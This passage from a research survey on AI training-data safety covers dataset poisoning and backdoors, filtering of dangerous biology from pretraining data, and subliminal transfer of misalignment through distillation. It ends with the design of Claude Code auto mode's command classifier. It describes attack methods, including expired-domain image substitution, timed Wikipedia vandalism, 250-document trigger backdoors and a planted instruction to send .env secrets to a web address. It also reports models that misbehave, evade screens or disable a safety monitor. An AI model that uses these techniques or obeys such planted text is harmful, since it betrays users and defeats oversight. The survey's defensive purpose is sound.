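RedSage also inherited the filtering done by FineWeb's creators, which saves work but means trusting their judgment. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that anyone who filters or manipulates a public dataset can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Records of what a dataset contains and how it was made reduce this risk. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) describes the Data Provenance Initiative at MIT as a significant step towards such transparency.

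### Split-view poisoning

Many image datasets are too large, or legally too risky, to distribute as files. Their maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this arrangement:

1. The maintainer collects an image, finds nothing wrong with it and adds its address to the list.
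2. The site's owner stops paying for the domain, and the registration expires.
3. An attacker buys the domain and puts a different image at the same address.
4. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the attacker's image.

They called this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. The lapsed Salesforce domain described earlier had the same weakness.

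For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million images. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to those domains. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025%, and a model trained on the altered data misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had actually carried out the attack.

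### What a stored hash can and can't detect

The defence is to store a cryptographic hash of each image *x* alongside its address. The user's software computes the hash of the downloaded image *x*′ and keeps the image only if

*H*(*x*′) = *H*(*x*).

Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the check rejects substituted images, but it also rejects images that their rightful owners have resized or compressed. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, almost all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

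Hashes also protect people only if their software checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets published image hashes, and the team added a check to the most widely used download tool.

A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer saved it, but the file may already have been harmful. Carlini and colleagues' second attack exploits this. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and anyone can predict to within about half an hour when a given article will be copied. An attacker can make a malicious edit just before then. Even if another editor reverses it minutes later, the snapshot keeps the bad version, and the snapshot's hash would match on every download. By a conservative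 estimate, such edits could have got into 6.5% of English articles, assuming that Wikipedia didn't block the attacker.

Delaying the data's release is a better defence here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Of the vandalism that editors eventually catch, they reverse about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Common Crawl can't easily do the same, because it has no trusted editors and no agreed correct version of each page.

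### A backdoor from 250 documents

An attack can work even when almost all of a source is clean. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

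Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. The attack worked on every size with 250 planted documents and failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

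Sampling a source is therefore a poor way to rule out such an attack. In a dataset of 410 million documents, 250 planted documents are one in 1.6 million, so a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 0.6% chance of seeing one. A better test is whether one person could add a few hundred documents to the source. A publisher's edited archive might prevent this, while a public forum would allow it even if its content looked much tidier.

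The gibberish backdoor is more of a nuisance than a danger, but it was easy to measure. Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. Again, the number of planted documents mattered more than their share of the data, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Number also mattered more than share when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

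*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more harmful kind of backdoor by planting documents that state, as a fact, which action goes with which trigger. Agents built on the poisoned models carried out the action even after otherwise clean instruction, preference and reinforcement training. The planted documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest model, so it is still unclear whether a few hundred documents would be enough for this kind of attack.

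Ordinary quality filters are an unreliable defence against planted text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use to feed bad data to AI crawlers. One tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of generated nonsense. Common Crawl captured 36 of its pages in two crawls, and one of those pages ended up in FineWeb, where the language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Most of the maze pages didn't get through, but the filters did much worse on flawed code from a tool called Poison Fountain. A standard code-filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of it, although an audit found defects in 66.5% of the code it examined. The researchers recommend checking whether content is correct, or where it came from.

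*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large models can learn useful information even from very noisy data, and that with enough computing power, not filtering for quality can work best. But this finding concerns low-quality text, not text planted by an attacker. An attacker's documents all reinforce the same association, so their effect doesn't average out as random errors do.

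### Deep Ignorance

Dangerous knowledge is a different problem, because the documents that teach it are often genuine papers from reputable journals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep a model from learning about biological threats by removing such documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter that works in two stages:

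1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on sensitive biology, and a second pass removed terms that didn't seem relevant. This left 6,178 terms. Software searches every document for them and passes any document with fewer than two.
2. **Classifier.** A small neural network reads the remaining documents in chunks and scores each chunk. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the software removes the whole document. The researchers set the threshold very low, at 0.0105, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

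Searching for words takes little compute, and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the documents. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

The researchers also tried the blocklist alone, which removes every document that the first stage flags. The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. For both filtered models, the researchers used the blocklist alone during the main part of pretraining, but for the second they added the classifier during the annealing stage. Random guessing would score 25% on both sets of biothreat questions.

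| Filter | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, annealing | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, options not shown | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

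When the model couldn't see the answer options, the filters brought its score close to that of guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the second filter halved its advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may be test-taking skill. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set, so O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

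General knowledge hardly changed, and the small gain in the last row may be due to chance. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but isn't itself dangerous, so the test doesn't directly measure how much the filter would hinder someone trying to build a weapon.

### Anthropic's filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe similar work at Anthropic on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring documents, from matching the names of dangerous substances to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude did best on a test set, with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.96, but running it on a whole training set would have cost too much, so they chose a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which scored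 0.94.

With the chosen threshold, accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction. They found no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, science or general knowledge. When they made the filter more aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the material they wanted to remove.

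Chen and colleagues also had Claude recheck the documents that the small model flagged, which should have made the filter more precise. Instead, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real web pages to test the classifiers reliably.

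### Filtering by token

Removing a whole document because of one or two problematic sentences also removes its harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of an article on growing vegetables in water that briefly mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. They filtered individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

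A model learns by reducing its loss, which measures how badly it predicts each token from the ones before it. Rathi and Radford changed the loss to

loss = −Σₜ *m*ₜ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *m*ₜ is 0 if a classifier has flagged token *x*ₜ as medical and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the flagged words but gets no practice in predicting them. In a stricter version, called removal, the software also replaces each flagged token with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

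They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the computing used to train a filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 when they removed tokens and about 30 when they removed documents. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but its results in subjects outside biology and medicine didn't suffer.

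Filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but even the largest of these is small. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a skill from the few examples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question.

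Even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's decisions. A weak classifier could still work if they set it to remove far more text, but then the model got worse at everything else. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a method that tolerates more labelling errors by training the model to store the unwanted knowledge in a designated set of parameters. Once the labelled examples have established this pattern, unlabelled examples on the same subject mostly update those parameters too.

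### How easily a model can relearn

Filtering would be especially useful for models that anyone can download, because users can fine-tune them to undo safeguards. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on papers about sensitive biology, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Suitable papers for this fine-tuning may also be hard to collect. The question sets and papers that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to put together.

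The filtered models still answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A safeguard added after pretraining reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a helpful passage. An agent that can search the web may therefore regain much of what the filter removed.

Two papers from autumn 2026 weaken the case that filtering leaves a model durably ignorant. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about one billion parameters. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. When the researchers also trained the model against predicting medical text, catching up took 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. These figures aren't directly comparable with O'Brien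 and colleagues' 305 million, because the models were smaller and predicting the wording of medical papers is easier than answering questions about them. But they show that a filter's apparent strength depends heavily on the test.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why the Deep Ignorance models relearned slowly. The researchers rescaled some of the unfiltered model's parameters without changing its answers. It then learned more slowly during fine-tuning than the filtered model, although it had been trained on all the sensitive papers. Slow relearning can therefore come from how a model's parameters are arranged, so it doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

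### Bad pages in good sources, and good science in the bin

The papers in the Deep Ignorance study show why source checks are a poor way to remove dangerous knowledge. The question set's creators had sorted biology papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, into 24,453 sensitive ones and 66,360 general ones. A rule based on source would have to accept or reject both groups together. Rejecting them would lose nearly three general papers for every sensitive one, and far more across PubMed as a whole.

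A content filter can separate sensitive documents from others, but imperfectly. On test documents, the blocklist caught about 98% of the sensitive ones, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was sensitive. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in much useful research. Adding the classifier restored nearly half of the flagged documents in the annealing stage. General tests might not reveal the remaining loss, because few of their questions concern subjects such as vaccine design. O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

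The harm from a missed document depends on the threat. Suppose that 1% of 410 million documents contain sensitive biology. A filter with 98% recall would miss about 82,000 of them. The Deep Ignorance results suggest that a model can remain fairly ignorant when a small share of the relevant text gets through. But the same recall could be far too low against poisoning. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through could plant 12,500 and expect 2% to pass, or write documents that the filter wasn't designed to catch.

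A content classifier needs labelled examples and some computing, and can then score any number of documents. Checking sources takes continuing work because domains change hands and sites change their rules about who may post. A developer could reasonably use content filters to remove dangerous knowledge from all sources, and reserve stricter source checks for places where strangers can add text. Both methods could still miss data that looks harmless but passes on an unwanted trait.

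### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually can't tell how well a leading company selects its training data. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, by what method or how it measured success. In Fortune (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the study's researchers, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" and attributes this to competition and concern about copyright. The same article cites OpenAI's statement that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the data for its open-weight model.

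Anthropic's post is more informative, since it compares methods and gives results for one threshold. But it doesn't report what share of documents the filter removed, or whether fine-tuning restores the lost knowledge. Chen and colleagues leave the fine-tuning question to future work. Because the post describes an experiment, it doesn't show which filters Anthropic uses for its released models.

The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers removed duplicates, sensitive personal information, and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content before training. It leaves harm-specific detection to future work.

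*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose from one release to the next, uses criteria that would make such statements easier to compare. They cover which methods a developer used to process its data, what each was for and how the developer carried it out. A developer describing how it applied a safety filter would ideally include the threshold, the share of each source removed and the error rates on real documents. O'Brien and colleagues published most of this along with their code and models, but withheld the documents they had removed, because a collection of the most sensitive papers could be misused.

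## Training data whose effect cannot be read from the text

A content filter can catch harmful training documents only if they contain something harmful. It can fail when a language model learns from text that another model wrote, because the text can pass on traits that it never mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Nature, 2026). It could affect many models because developers routinely use distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher).

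### Teacher, filter and student

The experiments follow four steps:

1. The researchers take a reference model and give a copy of it some trait, either by instructing it in the prompt or by fine-tuning it. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes text on an unrelated subject, for instance by continuing lists of numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that has the wrong format or might refer to the trait.
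4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the reference model on the remaining text. This copy is the student, and they test it for the trait.

In the best-known experiment, researchers instructed the teacher, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls. It wrote 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers used filtering and random sampling to select 10,000 that contained only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. The student model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on these sequences and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instructions had no comparable effect. The researchers found the same effect with four other animals and five kinds of tree, and when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. The results were less consistent for two families of open models, Qwen and Gemma, where the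 preference for some animals did not transfer at all.

Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. It may, for example, recommend violence in answer to an innocent question. Cloud and colleagues made another teacher this way from GPT-4.1 and had it write number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student on the rest. They then asked the student eight neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Almost 10% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4.1 and under 1% for students of two well-behaved teachers.

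A third experiment used step-by-step reasoning about school mathematics problems, a kind of text that developers do train on. The filter discarded every solution that had a wrong answer or that a language model judged even slightly suspect. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for the controls. Some of these answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity, which was far worse than anything in the training text.

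The percentages for these students and their controls differ enough to show that something harmful got through the filter, but they don't measure how dangerous the students are. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same score on the eight questions can misbehave in different ways, and proposes a broader benchmark with matched controls.

Several checks make it unlikely that the filter missed subtle references to the trait. A language model used to detect the trait in the training data did no better than chance. Putting the same examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, didn't change its favourite animal.

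### Why imitation carries more than the text

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain these results. Let the teacher and student start with the same parameters, *θ*₀. The teacher takes a small training step of size *ε* in the direction Δ_T, for instance one that makes it favour owls. For any input *x*, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *εv*(*x*). The student then takes one training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, on inputs that may have nothing to do with owls. If the student's loss is the squared difference between the outputs, its direction Δ_S satisfies

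Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ 2*ε* E[‖*v*(*x*)‖²] ≥ 0,

where E is the average over the student's training inputs. The product on the left is positive when the two directions partly agree. The right side is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's step made no difference to its outputs on any of those inputs. Outside that exceptional case, a small enough step also improves the student on the teacher's original task, which here means that it favours owls more. The proof also covers the loss function that developers normally use for language models.

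The shared starting point is essential. If the student had started with different parameters, the gap between the two models' outputs would mostly come from that difference, and closing the gap wouldn't necessarily move the student in the teacher's direction.

The researchers demonstrated the effect with a small image classifier. They trained a teacher model to recognise handwritten digits and gave it 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning. A student model trained only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise learned to recognise digits quite accurately, even though its training included no digit images or labels.

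The theorem covers one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. Real students take many steps and learn from samples of filtered text, not from the teacher's full outputs. The theorem therefore makes the experimental results less surprising, but it isn't enough to predict whether a particular dataset will pass on a particular trait.

In their summary of *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) say that filtering may be insufficient to prevent this transfer "even in principle". That is true of filters that look for meaning. But a student can learn the trait from the numbers only if those numbers differ statistically from an ordinary teacher's, so some test could detect the difference.

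Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that in small models, copying only how often a biased teacher used each number could reproduce part of the teacher's effect. Artificial sequences that copied only these frequencies kept between 40% and 92% of the original effect in three versions of a model called Pythia, and between 5% and 36% in four versions of another model, OLMo. Comparing a dataset with the output of a clean copy of the teacher might therefore reveal some biased teachers, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which statistics to compare and might not have a clean copy.

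### Transfer between different models

In the original experiments, training on number sequences reliably transferred a teacher's preference to a student only when the two had the same base model or closely matched ones. Among pairs of different OpenAI models, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed this transfer, and they reportedly started from the same parameters. If transfer never occurred between unrelated models, developers could prevent it by choosing an unrelated teacher.

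Later work shows that transfer can occur between unrelated models, but it is usually much weaker. Tang and colleagues trained many students under different settings and counted how many were more likely to name the target animal than any control student. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among the students counted.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
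|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Some results were far from the medians. One student with different starting parameters and data order gained 61.1 points. The models were small and had not been trained as chat assistants, so the figures may not apply to commercial models.

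*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap between larger models. A Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a student built on the same model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run.

Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a teacher's answers to general instructions got better at counting letters, reaching 59.8% accuracy in the most effective version. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on the task directly.

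Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed on a preference for targets such as the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and Catholicism, using ordinary question-and-answer text from which they had removed references to the target. In tests on three further models, success rates ranged from 6% to 96%, depending on the model and the target. None of the data-level defences they tested consistently stopped the effect, even when the filter had a full description of the attack or another model had reworded every answer.

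Prose can hint at a subject in ways that numbers can't. In one answer, the teacher that favoured Britain listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. The strictest filter removed that answer, but a large dataset can contain many fainter hints. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a summary of related experiments, describes the targets as broad concepts with many associations. These results mean that choosing an unrelated teacher offers little protection when the training data is prose, but they don't show that the hidden patterns in number sequences work equally well in any model.

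### What a record of origin can do

Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data came from, as well as how the finished model behaves. Their experiments support source checks, because knowing that a misaligned model wrote the text was more informative than reading the text itself. But source checks work only if the developer knows that the teacher model was misaligned, or can rule out every teacher model that could pass on a fault.

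A developer who knows that the teacher is faulty can easily decide to discard everything it wrote. In the mathematics experiment, the filter removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, but the rest still made the student misaligned. Discarding all of them would have prevented this.

The developer usually doesn't know when a teacher model is faulty. It may have tested the teacher and found nothing wrong, so an accurate record of the source would label the teacher's output as trusted. This is more likely if the teacher behaves well only when it detects a test. If someone later discovers the fault, the developer can still use the record to find every model trained on the teacher's output.

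Developers can exclude related teachers without knowing about the fault, but this rules out a lot of ordinary work, because companies often train new models on the outputs of earlier versions. Those earlier versions are the teachers most likely to pass on traits this way. It can also be hard to tell which models are related. The evidence that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share a starting point came from an interview with an OpenAI developer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two variants of one OLMo model and found that the signal in one variant's outputs also matched the other's internal direction for the trait. A rule against using the same model as teacher and student would therefore have to cover its variants.

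Earlier imitation can also make two models related. In the image experiment, a student with different starting parameters picked up some of the teacher's ability if it had first learned to imitate the teacher's initial outputs. A company that has distilled a rival's model may therefore have made its own model more susceptible to that rival's later outputs. A record of starting parameters wouldn't show this relationship. Text from the web often has no record of whether a model wrote it, or which one.

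A content filter that can't clean a dataset may still provide evidence that the dataset came from a bad source. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment, the filter removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's mathematics solutions, but only 12% and 23% of those from the two well-behaved teachers. A developer who noticed this could have investigated the teacher or dropped the whole dataset. Cloud and colleagues didn't test this as a way to detect faulty teachers, and it wouldn't help with a teacher whose outputs nearly all pass.

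### Data that passes a screen, and data that changes in a mixture

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate filter evasion at Anthropic, which nobody had attempted in the owl and mathematics experiments. They asked a Claude model to produce training data that would misalign a small research model, and let it practise against a screen similar to those the company uses. Given enough attempts, the Claude model succeeded. The test favoured the attacker, the company never deployed the resulting models, and this screen is one of several defences. But the result means that passing a content screen isn't enough to show that a dataset is safe.

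Even an accurate test of one dataset may not predict its effect when it is mixed with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden behaviour once developers add clean data of a similar kind. They suggest that the contrast with the clean examples teaches the model when the behaviour applies. The experiments mostly involved fine-tuning two small language models, so it isn't known whether this happens in large models or during pretraining.

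Other studies found different effects from diluting poisoned data with clean text. Adding clean text made little difference in the backdoor experiments with 250 planted documents, described earlier. It weakened the attack in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, because that attack depended on the poisoned share of the data. A developer therefore can't assume that mixing in clean data will make a questionable dataset safer.

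This is a problem for both source checks and content checks, because they normally approve one dataset or document at a time. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as a tag naming the model that wrote the text, before mixing datasets. They haven't tested this, and it conflicts with the idea of labelling each document's source so that the model can learn how much to rely on it.

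### Labels inside the training text

The source checks considered so far determine whether a document enters the training data. A label inside the document might instead affect what the model learns from it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

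The first stage trained the model on definitions that matched a made-up name, such as "xyz", to a famous person, such as Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the made-up names. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. The answers always fitted definitions with one tag and never fitted definitions with the other. For example, if a definition with the first tag matched "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen".

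In the second stage, the model saw new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions or answers about the new names. When the researchers then asked about those names, the model used the definitions with the reliable tag more than the others. Nobody had told it what either tag meant, so it must have learned this from the first stage.

The effect was small but statistically significant, and stronger in larger models. The model still learned something from the unreliable definitions. In one test, it did even better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this result. The experiment shows that a source label can influence learning, but not that a model will ignore what an unreliable source says.

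Work on pretraining, by contrast, has mostly used source labels to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a web address such as "en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the finished model also works without addresses. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens performed as well, on average, as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for a document's quality or topic didn't speed up training.

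Labels can also make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages. Models trained with labels did better when the prompt was long but worse when it was short, because they were less able to infer the kind of document from a little text. None of these three results shows whether a model learns fewer falsehoods from a site with a poor record.

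Marking a document as false is a more direct approach. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on invented documents that supported false claims, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Documents marked as false still shifted the models' beliefs, and the markers helped only when the claims were obviously false, such as a wrong law of gravity. The markers are therefore least useful for plausible falsehoods, which a content check would also be most likely to miss.

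The results of these studies may differ because the random tags acquired their meaning through training, where they predicted which definitions would be useful. A statement that a document is false depends on the model applying the warning while it learns from the text, and ordinary training may not teach it to do that. Nobody has compared the two kinds of label directly.

Anyone can also imitate a label that appears in the text. An attacker could start a web page with Wikipedia's address in the format the developer uses for labels. The developer's software would need to add the real label and delete any imitations, as a mail server deletes forged lines that claim to report the results of its checks.

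Even a correct label could have an unwanted effect. If one source contains poisoned data, the model might learn to associate that source's label with the hidden behaviour. Leaving labels out for the last part of training might weaken this association or only make it harder to notice. Developers would have to test the finished model with and without the labels to find out.

### Testing the trained model

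An experiment on labels should train a model on the same false claims under four conditions: attributed to a source that has been reliable, attributed to one that has been unreliable, accompanied by an explicit warning, and unlabelled. The labels work if, in tests, the model relies on the claims much less often after learning them from the unreliable source or with the warning than after learning them unlabelled. The model should also still learn true statements from the reliable source. The experiment would be most useful if it trained large models from scratch, included plausible falsehoods, and let attackers forge labels.

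Asking the model whether the claim is true wouldn't be enough. Slocum and colleagues also gave their models tasks where the claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They told the models that their training had included something false, had another model argue against the claim, and examined the models' internal activity. Plausible false claims often survived these tests, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge usually held up less well.

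A direct test for subliminal learning is to train a copy of the student on the suspect data and compare it with a copy trained on similar data from a clean teacher. Nobody then has to find the signal in the text. The copy should train on the same mixture of data as the real model, because testing each dataset separately can miss effects that appear only when datasets are combined. This would take a lot of compute for a large model, and a smaller copy might not react in the same way.

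The tests also need to cover more than the suspected trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a student model picks up its teacher's preference, related preferences tend to rise too, so the student may change in ways the developer didn't think to test for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether a model's harmful answers can be linked to particular training examples through the changes those examples made to the model. A reliable method could help developers find the data behind a fault, even when the text looks harmless.

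Audits of finished models have had some success. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a person using an automated auditing tool identified three models trained to commit sabotage and cleared two harmless ones. The sabotage was easy to recognise. For example, a model disabled a safety monitor it had been asked to repair. The test didn't include subtler cases. Draganov and colleagues found that audits sometimes detected the preferences they had planted, but did worse when a preference appeared only after a trigger. They recommend combining records of origin, checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model.

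A fair comparison would give four teams the same datasets, some of them from teacher models with faults that the teams don't know about. One team would see only the records of origin, another only the text, a third only models trained on the data, and the fourth all three. Each team would have the same budget and would decide which datasets to reject. The organisers would then count the faulty datasets each team caught at the same false positive rate, with separate results for numbers and prose, and for student models related and unrelated to the teacher.

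## What a monitor should see and whether it should believe the agent

Developers can't rule out every fault in a trained model, so many also run a monitor while the model is in use. An agent that is about to delete a file usually gives a reason. It may give it to the user, put it in a description attached to the command, or work through the decision in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. The monitor's designer has to decide how much of this the monitor should see.

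An agent's account of its actions, including its reasoning, may reveal things the actions don't, such as whether it gave a wrong answer by mistake or on purpose. But the account is also a self-declaration, and a hijacked or overconfident agent can make a harmful action sound routine. Anthropic and Google have built reviewers that work without most of the agent's account, while OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning.

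### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. In auto mode, a Claude model acting as a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules still allow the agent to read files, search, and edit files inside the project without a review. Shell commands, web requests, and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

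The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes two kinds of text before the classifier reads the record:

- **What the agent wrote**, including its messages, its reasoning and its descriptions of its own tool calls. Otherwise the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had implicitly approved the step earlier.
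- **What the tools returned**, such as web pages and the contents of files, because hostile instructions usually arrive this way.

One of Anthropic's examples involves a file telling the agent to post the project's ".env" file, which typically holds passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". The proposed action goes through auto mode like this:

1. The agent opens the file containing the instruction. Reading is on the list of safe actions, so the classifier isn't involved.
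2. A separate probe scans the text for injections and can add a warning to what the agent reads. Suppose it misses this one.
3. The agent believes the instruction and proposes a command that sends the passwords to the address. This is a shell command, so it goes to the classifier.
4. Claude Code strips out the planted text and anything the agent wrote about needing to validate the file. Only the user's request and the bare command remain.
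5. The classifier makes a quick first pass, answering yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt, so it flags the command.
6. The classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it. The user never asked to send secrets to an outside address, so it blocks the command.
7. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user, or stops if nobody is there.

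The classifier didn't need the agent's reason for trying to send the file. In other cases, the missing text would have helped. For example, a user tells the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The classifier doesn't receive the search results, so it can't determine whether the agent found the job there or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injections.

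Anthropic also chose the classifier's inputs through testing. When the classifier could read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of "overeager" actions, in which the agent went further than the user wanted. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The removal isn't complete. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a guide on a personal website, the classifier also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for the agent. A project copied from a stranger could include a CLAUDE.md file with malicious instructions.

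### How often the classifier is wrong

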